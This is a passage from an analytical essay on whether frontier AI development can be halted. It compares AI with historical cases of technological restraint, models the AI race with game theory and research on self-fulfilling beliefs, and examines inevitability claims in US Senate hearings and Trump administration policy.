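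The other countries went ahead. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. The Soviet airliner carried passengers for only seven months. But only 14 Concordes entered airline service. They used about as much fuel as a jumbo jet carrying four times as many passengers, and the American ban closed off many of the routes that might have made money.

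It is hard to say how far the US abandoned its supersonic airliner out of restraint and how far because it was a bad investment. The case still helps in judging the argument from competition, because the US dropped out of a race against both allies and its main enemy and lost little by it. Boeing went on to dominate long-distance travel with slower aircraft. Being overtaken matters only if the technology is valuable, and politicians in 1971 had been told that this one was. The ban on supersonic flights over land lasted more than half a century before President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025.

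### Human cloning and gene-edited babies

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies. In 2001, 88% of Americans told Gallup that cloning humans was morally wrong. Nearly thirty years after the announcement of Dolly's birth, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person.

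The ban on human cloning may have held because demand was very low, as Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development*, a survey of attempts to restrain technologies. Barnett and colleagues call cloning a genuine counterexample to their view but give it little weight, because a country would wait decades for any competitive advantage. Grace counts human genetic modification among the valuable technologies that countries have barely pursued, even without an explicit agreement, although it could make them more competitive. These views are compatible, because a country might gain a great deal from such technologies in the long run, while a politician who allowed them today would get the blame and none of the benefit.

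Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, an international summit of scientists had said it would be irresponsible to create such children until researchers understood the risks and society broadly agreed to it. A third edited child was born later. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

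He Jiankui's small team broke a worldwide norm when it created gene-edited twins. Several American scientists had learned of his plans before the twins were born, and some advised him against going ahead, but none raised a public alarm. The breach did not start a race, however. Other scientists condemned him, and China tightened its law. The norm may now be weakening because American start-ups began raising money in 2025 for research on editing embryos safely.

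### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers considered such weapons unreliable and thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. They also feared that American research would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. Public anger played a smaller part, helping to prompt a review after thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah in 1968, although a chemical nerve agent had killed them rather than a biological weapon.

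The US, Britain and the Soviet Union then led negotiations on the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing or stockpiling these weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Some of the scientists involved later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

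The treaty therefore failed for almost two decades to restrain one of its most powerful members. The US suspected the Soviet Union of cheating but did not restart its own programme. It could take that risk because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An American government that believed China was secretly building superintelligence might think it had no comparable protection.

Sandberg thinks the taboo against these weapons and broad political agreement have kept them from spreading further, though he sees the danger growing. Weapons laboratories are hard to detect because they can look like vaccine factories.

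### Large gains that people gave up

None of these four cases refutes Mechanize's narrower claim, because the gains were slow, doubtful or available in other ways. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for harder cases, in which someone could have expected substantial gains from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

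Geoengineering here means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and campaign groups have nonetheless prevented even small experiments. The taboo on research weakened quickly after the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, and the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years. Scientists can hold back a field very effectively, but their restraint may depend on a few prominent people.

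Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines might have made the vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. The ethics boards that approve medical research had little reason to allow it, because the public blames regulators when a trial goes wrong but seldom blames them for deaths caused by delay.

These examples come closest to refuting the claim, but AI Impacts raises a serious doubt about who would have profited. A vaccine maker that infected volunteers would have risked its reputation and might not have sold many more doses. Even when a technology would hugely benefit society, there may not be strong pressure to develop it if its potential developers would gain little, whereas AI companies expect to gain a great deal.

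### What lists of halted technologies leave out

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, gathered a much longer list for Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). It includes nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, radioactive "death dust", and plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a weapon. This only partly weakens Mechanize's main example, because restraint kept the number of nuclear-armed countries small but did not prevent the invention of the bomb.

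Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been because they remember the weapons that armies used better than the ones nobody built. When people hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume it would never have worked, even if officials rejected it because they feared the risks.

Lists of halted technologies can overstate restraint by including some that were simply poor investments. Maas writes that electric cars lost to petrol ones in the early twentieth century because buyers came to see petrol engines as more masculine. But batteries at the time stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, so electric cars might have lost anyway. AI Impacts' definition is better at excluding such cases because it requires evidence that somebody expected to gain from the technology, and it would probably exclude the American supersonic airliner.

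Secrecy also makes restraint look more successful than it is. In 1985, a list of countries that had given up biological weapons might have included the Soviet Union, which was still secretly developing them.

These lists also can't show how often attempts at restraint succeed. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation. If half proved genuine, there would be 80 successes, but nobody has counted all the failures to compare them with. Sandberg describes several, including failed attempts to suppress file sharing and recreational drugs. The definition of failure is also debatable. Sandberg puts Canada's ban on margarine among the less successful attempts, though by his dates it lasted from 1886 to 1949, and many people would consider a halt to AI of that length a success.

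### How AI compares

Sandberg finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides on the ban and enforces it. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives to develop it are strong, and when many parties are involved. The table applies similar tests to the four cases and to frontier AI, and its entries are rough judgements.

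| | Economic value | Military value | Capable actors | Ease of detection | Visible harm before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear power in Germany** | High, but with substitutes | Little | One government could decide for Germany | Very easy | Disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima |
| **Supersonic airliners** | Doubtful | Little | Three national or joint projects | Very easy | Noise from test flights |
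| **Human cloning and heritable gene editing** | Low at first, perhaps high later | None soon | Many laboratories | Hard before a birth | No harm to people, but many failures in animals |
| **Biological weapons** | None | Disputed | Many states | Hard | Japanese attacks on China in the Second World War |
| **Frontier AI** | Very high | High | A few companies, mostly in the US and China | Fairly easy for the largest data centres, hard for smaller ones | Some incidents, but no disaster like Chernobyl |

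Restraint is easier because few actors can develop advanced AI and the data centres are large. AI's economic and military value makes restraint much harder, as does the lack of a single authority over both the US and China. Maas adds that countries found it easier to stop on their own when a project was far from finished, its payoff was uncertain and it produced nothing to sell in the meantime. AI companies, by contrast, already sell each model while they work on the next.

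AI is easier to detect while it is being trained than after it is finished. Training a frontier model resembles nuclear power because it requires a large facility that is hard to hide. A finished model is more like the encryption software that the US tried to keep from spreading in the 1990s. People could copy the code anywhere, and according to Barnett and colleagues, the government's effort collapsed within five years. This is another reason a halt is more likely to work if it comes before anyone trains a dangerous model.

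The lack of substitutes for AI is less of a problem than Mechanize suggests if a halt applies only to training. Nothing else does everything that AI can do, but existing models could be used instead of stronger ones for many purposes, much as coal and gas replaced German nuclear reactors. A government that wanted a decisive military advantage or a company that hoped to automate all work would find them poor substitutes.

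AI may also require more complete compliance than the earlier technologies did. The danger from nuclear power grows with the number of plants, so a country that builds half as many is roughly half as exposed. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case the restraint achieved with nuclear power would not be enough. Sandberg notes that none of the bans he studied was completely effective. The norm against heritable human gene editing survived He Jiankui's breach, which led to the birth of three children, but the world might not recover from one breach of a ban on uncontrollable AI.

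Visible harm is the condition that could change fastest. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* examines the 1979 partial meltdown of an American reactor, which by most estimates did little damage but led to major efforts to regulate nuclear power. The Fukushima accident in Japan changed German policy within months. But German campaigners had spent decades building opposition, and an earlier government had already agreed on a phase-out that Merkel could return to. An AI accident would probably have less effect in a country without a similar movement or an existing plan.

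Technologies are sometimes halted before they do harm. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle. Few armies seem to have wanted these weapons, so governments gave up little by agreeing.

Governments might also come to want advanced AI less. Grace argues that if a superintelligent AI would probably destroy its builders, it is as useless to them as any machine nobody bothers to make. The high values for AI in the table assume that developers can control what they build. A government that stopped believing this would have much less reason to race, even if its rivals carried on.

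## How a belief that AI cannot be stopped can make itself true

If enough people believe that nobody will stop AI, their belief may become one of the reasons nobody does. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the American sociologist Robert Merton gave that name to a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. His main example was a run on an imaginary bank in 1932, set off by a false rumour that it was insolvent.

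Another of Merton's examples is closer to the AI race. The leaders of two countries believe that war between them is inevitable, so each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones. Their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps cause it. Anyone who predicted the war can then cite it as proof that they were right.

Merton also described a real case, in which white trade unionists in the US excluded Black workers because they thought of them as strikebreakers. Many Black workers, shut out of the unions and of most other jobs, then had little choice but to take work from employers whose staff were on strike. Merton's evidence that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking was that Black workers almost stopped breaking strikes in industries where unions began to admit them.

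Bank runs are a weaker example of a self-fulfilling prophecy than they seem. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed studies of American banks and found little evidence that runs often ruined solvent ones, even in the Chicago panic of 1932, where Merton set his story. Runs did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily. But large depositors knew more about a bank's finances than the people in the queue, and their confidence kept sound banks from failing.

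A false belief that AI cannot be stopped would have little effect if the people with the most influence knew it was false. It could become true only by changing what rivals expect of each other, how much support people think a slowdown has, how people feel about AI, or where investors put their money.

### What rivals expect of each other

In the assurance game described earlier, each side gets 4 if both slow down, 2 if both race, 0 if it slows down alone and 3 if it races alone. Let p be the chance, in one side's opinion, that the other will slow down. On average, that side can expect:

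- from slowing down, 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p;
- from racing, 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2.

Slowing down is the better choice only if 4p is greater than p + 2, which means that p must be above two-thirds.

Suppose that two governments each put the chance that the other will slow down at 70%. Slowing down has an expected value of 2.8 for each of them and racing 2.7, so both slow down and get 4. Now suppose that advisers persuade each government that the other is less likely to slow down, and both estimates fall to 60%. Slowing down is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and get 2. Neither the danger from AI nor what each government wants has changed. Each then sees the other racing, which seems to prove the advisers right.

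The required chance is above half because a side loses more from one mistake than from the other. A side that slows down while its rival races gets 2 less than if it had raced. A side that races while its rival slows down gets only 1 less than if it had slowed down too. Biggs thinks unequal losses like these explain why people act on rumours they only half believe. A depositor who withdraws money from a sound bank loses very little, while one who leaves it in a failing bank may lose everything.

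Deposit insurance protects people who trust a bank that then fails. Biggs cites an estimate that state deposit insurance halved the number of American banks that suspended withdrawals because of runs in the 1920s. Verification could similarly protect a government that slows down AI development when its rival does not. If the government found out that its rival had not slowed down early enough to recover some of the lost ground, its payoff would be 1 rather than 0, and it would need only a 50% chance that its rival would slow down to justify taking the risk.

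Expectations make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoff for racing alone is 5. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 3p + 2 for racing and 4p for holding back, so racing is better whatever p is. Someone who predicts that both sides will race is right, but both would have raced without the prediction. A belief about what a rival will do can therefore be self-fulfilling only in the assurance game.

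Pessimism can also keep rivals in a prisoner's dilemma they might otherwise have escaped. If inspections had a two-thirds chance of catching a cheater in time, racing alone would be worth 3 on average instead of 5, and the game would become the assurance game. But someone has to develop those inspections first, and governments that think a joint slowdown is hopeless have little reason to pay for them.

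Rivals can end up racing even when each knows that the other would rather not. Suppose the US government is sure that China's leaders would prefer a joint slowdown, but thinks they expect the US to race. In the assurance game, China would race if it expected that, so the US should race too. This race starts from a mistaken second-order belief, meaning a belief about what others believe or will do. Such mistakes are one reason non-binding public offers to slow down can matter.

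### How one developer can decide what five do

With more than two developers, the outcome can depend on a single one of them. The American sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using riots as his main example. Some people will start a riot by themselves, while others join only after a certain number of people already have. Granovetter called that number a person's threshold.

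Suppose that there are five AI developers, and each will slow down once it has seen enough of the others do so:

| How many others each developer needs to see slow down first | Result |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | All five slow down |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Nobody slows down |

In the first row, the developer with a threshold of 0 slows down without waiting for anyone. The developer that needs to see one other slow down then follows, then the one that needs to see two, and so on until all five have slowed. In the second row, the first developer is slightly more cautious and wants to see one other slow down before it does. The other four are as willing as before, but all five now wait because none will go first.

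An outsider who saw the second group racing might conclude that none of the companies wanted to slow down, when all five were willing. If a law or an accident made any one slow down, the other four would follow. If only one company was prepared to go first, the inevitability claim could do great damage by convincing just that company.

The effect of a developer that refuses to slow down under any conditions depends on which developer it replaces. If it replaces the one with a threshold of 4, the other four still slow down, but if it replaces the one with a threshold of 1, only one company does. The model assumes that developers can see each other slow down and care only about how many have done so. A real company would probably care much more about its closest rival than a distant one, and nobody knows the real thresholds.

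### What people think other people want

Voters and politicians also have to guess what others think. A voter who assumes that few people want AI to slow down may not bother to ask for a slowdown, and a politician who assumes the same has little reason to propose one. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what the group thinks.

Climate policy has given researchers their clearest examples. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 American adults what share of the country supported four policies. They then compared the guesses with polls that had described the policies in the same words:

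| Policy | Actual support (%) | Average guess (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, returned to people through tax breaks | 67 | 36.6 |
| Renewable energy projects on public land | 80 | 43.4 |
| Electricity from 100% renewable sources | 66 | 39.5 |
| The Green New Deal | 66 | 37.9 |

On each policy, roughly 80% of people or more guessed too low. Republicans' guesses were the lowest, but even Democrats thought that less than half of the country agreed with them. Politicians may be no better informed. Sparkman and his co-authors cite an earlier study in which many congressional staff underestimated how popular limits on carbon pollution were in their own districts.

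The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) draws on almost 130,000 interviews from 125 countries. It found that 69% of people would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. On average, people guessed that 43% would, and they guessed too low in every country, according to Our World in Data. Andre and colleagues think this is an obstacle to climate action because people are more willing to contribute when they expect others to.

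Part of the gap may arise because people tend to underestimate large percentages and overestimate small ones, which pulls their guesses towards the middle. That could explain why people guess 55% when the answer is 69%, but not why they guess 43%.

The size of the gap also depends on the question. *Regional variation in social norm nudges*, a study of 7,191 Europeans, found that 70% supported the less ambitious of two sets of EU climate goals, and 70% thought others did. But 28% supported the goals completely, and only 9% thought others did. People judged the direction of opinion well but underestimated its strength. A similar mistake about AI could matter a lot, since politicians can easily learn that most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and their main doubt is how much voters care.

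If these mistakes hold back action, correcting them should help, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes earlier studies in which people quickly changed their behaviour after learning what others really thought. It also cites the economist Timur Kuran, who argued that a regime can last for years because people hide their opposition, then collapse suddenly when they discover how many others share it. Granovetter's model predicts the same kind of sudden change.

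A more recent experiment is less encouraging. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) tested 3,653 people in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how many of their fellow citizens believed in human-caused climate change. Telling some participants the true figures had almost no effect on their willingness to change their own lives or their support for government action. They became slightly more willing to express their opinions, but the increase was so small that it might have been due to chance.

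No published study seems to have tested whether people underestimate support for slowing AI, but there is some reason to expect that they do. Sparkman and colleagues describe research in which people's idea of public opinion lagged behind actual opinion, especially when opinion had changed recently and the law had not. That fits AI in the US, where concern jumped in 2023 and Congress has done little since. But Americans have heard for decades that climate policy divides the parties. AI divides them less, so people may judge opinion about it more accurately.

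Pollsters also rarely ask whether people think anyone could stop or control AI. Cave and Coughlan's *Scary Robots* reports a British survey from before ChatGPT that asked people whether they could influence AI. Respondents felt they had no control over how it developed. Some said companies or governments had all the power, and others thought technology follows its own course.

In June 2026 the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 British adults for King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), and 70% thought they would find it difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. This question was about daily life rather than what governments can do, and someone who cannot avoid breathing polluted air may still think a government could clean it up. So it is unclear how many people believe that nobody can stop AI, or how many have given up on a slowdown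 because of that belief.

### Coming to like what seems certain

People might also stop objecting to AI because they think it is coming anyway. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, looked for a similar effect just before the 2000 US presidential election between George W. Bush and Al Gore. They surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and people without a party, led different respondents to think that each candidate was more or less likely to win, and then asked how desirable each result would be.

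*Sour Grapes and Sweet Lemons* (Jost, Jimenez and Kay, 2001), an earlier version of the paper, reports that Democrats and Republicans liked a candidate more when they thought he was more likely to win, even if they opposed him. People without a party showed no such pattern. People seem to adjust their feelings when they care about a result they cannot change. The sample was small once divided between three groups and several forecasts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

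In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin compared people's views in the days just before and just after three expected changes: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a ban on smoking in certain places in Ontario, and Donald Trump's first inauguration. In all three cases, people viewed the change more favorably once it had happened. They had known for some time that it was coming and had lived with it for only a few days, so their views most likely shifted because the change had become real.

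If people react to AI this way, each new model could make the next one more acceptable. But two of Laurin's three events were restrictions, and people came to view those more favorably too, so a law that slowed AI might also gain support once it was in force. The effect may not last. Germans turned against their country's nuclear phase-out while German law made the phase-out look almost certain.

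Opinion about AI has mostly become more negative, the opposite of what this theory predicts. King's College London found that the share of British adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% to 52% between October 2023 and June 2026. Gallup (2026) found that Americans of all ages had become more familiar with AI and more negative about it.

These trends do not rule out some adjustment, because opinion might have worsened even faster without it. AI has also kept changing, unlike a bottle ban after it takes effect. But if believing AI is inevitable does make people more accepting of it, other influences have so far outweighed that effect.

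### Money that follows a forecast

Investors and engineers have to plan years ahead, so their expectations can influence what gets built. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, examined an example in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. Early American long-range missiles could miss by a few kilometres. By the 1980s the best usually landed within a couple of hundred metres of their targets.

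MacKenzie argued that improvements in missile accuracy depended on people who wanted accuracy and expected more of it, and were not simply the natural course of the technology. Air force officers wanted missiles that could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. Engineers who thought greater accuracy was possible persuaded the officers to pay for it, and fear that the Soviet Union would achieve it first helped sustain the funding.

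Similar navigation equipment developed differently in airliners. Once it was accurate enough to guide an aircraft across an ocean, airlines preferred lower costs and better reliability to more accuracy. MacKenzie concluded that a technology can keep advancing in one direction partly because people believe it will and put their money and careers into making that happen.

He saw the same process in Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip will keep doubling at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised the interval to two years, and the industry stayed fairly close to that pace for decades.

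The forecast helped because making a better chip takes many companies, and Moore's law gave them all the same target. A firm that designs chip-making machines must decide years in advance how small the components will be. If it plans for components that are too large, its machines will be out of date when they arrive, and if it plans for components that are too small, nobody will be ready to use the machines. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that listed the problems it had to solve and the deadline for each.

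But belief alone was not enough to make a forecast come true. In the early 2000s Intel expected its processors to reach about 10 gigahertz within a decade. The company had a strong incentive to meet that forecast, but the chips became too hot and speeds stalled at around 4 gigahertz.

Belief in a forecast can make it come true for a while, even when the forecast has no real basis. Biggs gives the example of Charles Ponzi, who promised investors in Boston a return of 50% in 45 days from trading in postal coupons. He never made the trades. By January 1920 his agent had persuaded 17 people to invest about $100 each. Ponzi paid them with money from later investors, the news spread, and some 20,000 people invested in July alone. Early investors received real returns until the scheme collapsed.

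AI investment is much closer to Moore's law than to a Ponzi scheme, because the money buys chips and research that produce better models. Investors fund this work because they expect AI to keep improving, and it keeps improving partly because they fund it. They also need to believe that nobody will stop it. Few companies would lease a data centre for 30 years if they expected a halt in five, and once they have signed such a lease, a halt would cost them more.

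Expecting a halt could likewise make it easier to carry out. If investors came to expect a halt on training in 2030, they would sign shorter leases and lend less for projects that depended on stronger models, so there would be less to lose by 2030. The fall in share prices after the midterm elections suggests that investors do revise their expectations when politics changes, although a one-day fall does not show that they changed their plans.

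### Whether the belief causes the race or reports it

The belief that AI will not be stopped could make itself true, but people may instead hold it simply because they have good evidence for it. Biggs proposes telling the two apart by asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. An insolvent bank will fail whatever its depositors think, while a sound one would have survived if they had ignored the rumour. For AI, the question is whether development would slow if the main companies and governments came to expect restraint from each other, with the technology, profits and dangers unchanged.

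The expectation that others will keep developing AI probably influences some decision-makers more than others. President Trump would apparently want to race even if China stopped, so his expectations about China do not keep him racing. The belief is more likely to have mattered at Anthropic, whose leaders dropped their promise to pause when they expected competitors to carry on. They might well have kept it if they had expected competitors to stop too. But even that would show only that the belief changed one company's policy. Keeping the promise would have changed the race as a whole only if other developers had responded.

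Researchers studying schools have separated expectations that cause an outcome from those that only predict it. Biggs describes studies that recorded teachers' expectations, then checked whether these predicted pupils' later results after controlling for earlier ones. In principle, a similar study could record what AI executives expect of their rivals and test whether the pessimists later race harder than others with similar funding and models. But there are too few frontier developers for good statistics, and executives have reasons to misreport their expectations.

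The school studies also suggest that a belief can be mostly accurate and still have an effect. Teachers' expectations usually matched what pupils had already achieved. Yet when researchers told teachers that certain pupils, actually picked at random, had unusual potential, those pupils did somewhat better. In the most favourable experiments, 63% of them scored above the midpoint of the other pupils, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Similarly, profits and national rivalry might cause most of the AI race, while the belief that AI will not be stopped makes the race somewhat harder to end.

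Biggs reserves the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for cases in which at least some of the people involved do not realize that their own belief is helping to cause the result. Drivers in Britain knowingly keep to the left because they expect everyone else to, so he calls this a convention. Many people in AI are like those drivers. They say openly that they race because others do, so they already know that their expectations cause the race.

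A convention can still change if everyone changes at once. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right one morning in September 1967, after years of preparation. No driver could have switched safely alone, but none had to guess what the others would do, because the government had set the time. The comparison makes stopping AI look a little easier than it is, because a developer in the prisoner's dilemma would gain by racing on after the others stopped, whereas no driver wanted to stay on the left once the others had switched.

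### When a claim of inevitability provokes resistance

A forecast can also make itself false. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" but mentioned it only in a footnote, and Biggs notes that researchers have paid it little attention since. People who hear that AI will take their jobs whatever they do may give up, or they may join a campaign.

One experiment suggests that people accept a restriction they cannot escape but resent one they might still prevent. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons asked people about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. People who read that the change was definitely going ahead liked it more than a comparison group did, while those who read that it would probably go ahead but had a small chance of failing liked it less. The experiment was about a limit on people's own freedom, so it may apply better to AI at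 work than to the training of frontier models.

If the result carries over to AI, a claim of inevitability should reduce opposition only while people find it completely convincing. A visible success for opponents could turn acceptance into resistance. The Port Washington vote to restrict data centres came between the two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys. Opposition to local data centres rose from the first survey to the second, and all of the increase was in strong opposition.

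The timing fits the idea that people resist what they think they can stop, but does not prove it. Most respondents had probably never heard of Port Washington, and rising electricity bills could have had the same effect. In the British survey, most people thought they could hardly avoid AI, yet more than 40% were limiting their use of it. Their most common reason was concern about privacy and data security, which suggests that many were protecting themselves rather than trying to slow AI down.

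Trump's refusal to slow AI has not made his policy popular either. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of American adults disapproved of his handling of AI in the autumn of 2026. Some of them disapprove of nearly everything he does, so the figure is a poor measure of resistance to the claim that AI cannot be stopped. But it suggests that most people don't become content without a slowdown just because a president rules one out.

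## How inevitability claims are used in policy debate

Few people in policy debates reject a slowdown as bluntly as President Trump did. More often, they treat a halt as out of the question without arguing against it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined how this happened in six AI hearings held by a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024.

### What senators heard

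The hearings produced 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped short passages by theme. Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies serve the country's values and interests by building it. Senators often repeated these claims.

The list of witnesses does not fully support Leach's claim that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. It classes eight of the 21 simply as industry, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and three more as both industry and research. One of those three, Yoshua Bengio, had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The remaining ten included academics, media executives and former employees of AI companies.

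At the September 2023 hearing, William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". He said developers had published their algorithms widely and anyone could send AI software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, had said in May that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Dally was right that nobody can recall software that is already public. But that is little reason to think nobody can stop the development of stronger models, which require large numbers of the chips his company sells.

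Leach's main example of a senator influenced by the claim is Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee. In July 2023, Blumenthal mentioned experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush in the Wild West, with few law enforcers. Leach concludes that Blumenthal's belief in inevitability kept him from considering any law that would slow AI or limit the companies building it, even though he thought superhuman AI might be a couple of years away.

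The official record of that hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), supports only part of this reading. Blumenthal dismissed a pause in one sentence while discussing the training of American workers, and he had earlier called AI "an inexorable flow of development". But he also proposed licences for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, independent testing, and a new agency with real enforcement power. By refusing a licence, a regulator could stop a company from building a particular model.

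Leach coded the passages alone, so nobody checked whether another reader would have sorted them the same way, and a single subcommittee may not be typical of Congress. The study also does not count how often senators repeated or disputed each belief. At the last hearing, in September 2024, a senator (evidently Blumenthal) said that testimony had "assured us that the horse was not out of the barn", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. The study is good evidence that senators heard the claim and sometimes repeated it, but it does not measure whether the claim changed any bill or vote.

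### How the claim redirects an argument

People often use the claim to shift debate from whether to build something to how to build it. Altman told senators in May 2023 that OpenAI could give people and institutions time to get used to its technology, or it could build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. Leach calls this a false choice because it takes for granted that the company will build the technology. Gradual release is clearly better, but a senator who chooses it has accepted, without discussion, that the technology will be built.

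People who want AI regulation also call it inevitable. Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, records Blumenthal telling the September hearing that there would be regulation and "The only question is how soon and what". He was urging colleagues to accept regulation, and he hoped for a law by the end of the year. Three years later, Congress had passed neither the licensing system nor the agency he proposed.

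Dally also argued that rivals would build AI anyway. He said that no country, and certainly no company, controlled a choke point in AI development, and that other countries were building AI "with or without US components". Seven weeks earlier Amodei had told the same subcommittee that AI production did have bottlenecks, from chip-making equipment to the chips themselves. US export controls were already limiting Nvidia's sales to China, so the company had an obvious interest in persuading senators that such limits were pointless. Each man was partly right, because Chinese developers have since struggled to get enough chips but have stayed within months of American developers.

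Even if rivals would carry on, that is an objection only to slowing down alone. Dally told the senators that safe AI required countries to work together, but he did not discuss whether they might agree on restraint.

Some speakers make restraint sound foreign or disloyal. At a hearing on election deepfakes, Rijul Gupta, head of the company Deep Media, cautioned senators against adopting China's approach. He contrasted China's state-driven regulation with Europe's focus on rights and America's reliance on markets. Gupta agreed that something needed to be done, but his contrast made a powerful regulator sound like a Chinese idea, even though the US government has long licensed drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors.

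Appeals to patriotism can support regulation just as well. Leach quotes Senator Amy Klobuchar's phrase "American way of putting things in place" as an example of nationalism favouring a hands-off approach, but in the Senate Judiciary Committee record she was asking for guardrails, so that the US would not leave the rules to other countries. At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted Congress to protect American workers and families from a handful of enormous companies.

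Leach observes that industry witnesses treated AI as inevitable but also so fragile that strict rules could stunt it. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, to avoid hindering innovation. Just before he mentioned the genie, Dally spoke of keeping AI safe "without suppressing innovation". If rules could suppress AI development, stopping it is not impossible.

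A speaker can consistently say that AI cannot be stopped and that rules would harm it. The American industry might be easy to damage while AI remains impossible to stop worldwide, because foreign developers would take its place. Rules could also slow AI without ending it. But a speaker who means either of these should say so, because both are much weaker than the claim that AI cannot be stopped. The first also depends on foreign developers being good enough to replace American ones, and anyone who makes the second accepts that AI can be slowed.

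### The AI Action Plan

*Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, starts from the claim that the US is in a race for global dominance in AI. It says that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It then proposes more than 90 federal actions, including faster permits for data centres, fewer rules for developers, and limits on AI funding for states with burdensome regulations.

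The plan did not consider whether the US should slow down, but it called for research into controlling AI systems and for tests of whether frontier models threaten national security. So officials who assumed the race would continue still saw some dangers.

The administration treated it as inevitable that some country would win the AI race, but it clearly believed that governments could affect how fast AI advanced. It warned that bureaucracy could "smother" the technology at an early stage, and it set out 90 measures to speed up development.

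### The fight over state laws

Three weeks before the administration published the plan, its allies in Congress lost a vote on state regulation. The House had passed a budget bill in May 2025 that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban, voted with the majority after a compromise collapsed.

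The vote shows that the race argument can fail badly, but not that 99 senators wanted AI to slow down. Many Republican governors objected to losing their powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children and musicians, and Democrats objected to blocking state laws with no federal law to replace them. Once the ban was clearly going to fail, its remaining supporters had little reason to vote for it.

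In November 2025 Republicans tried again to find support for a ban, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Congress did not pass one, and Trump turned to his own powers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) traces what followed:

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
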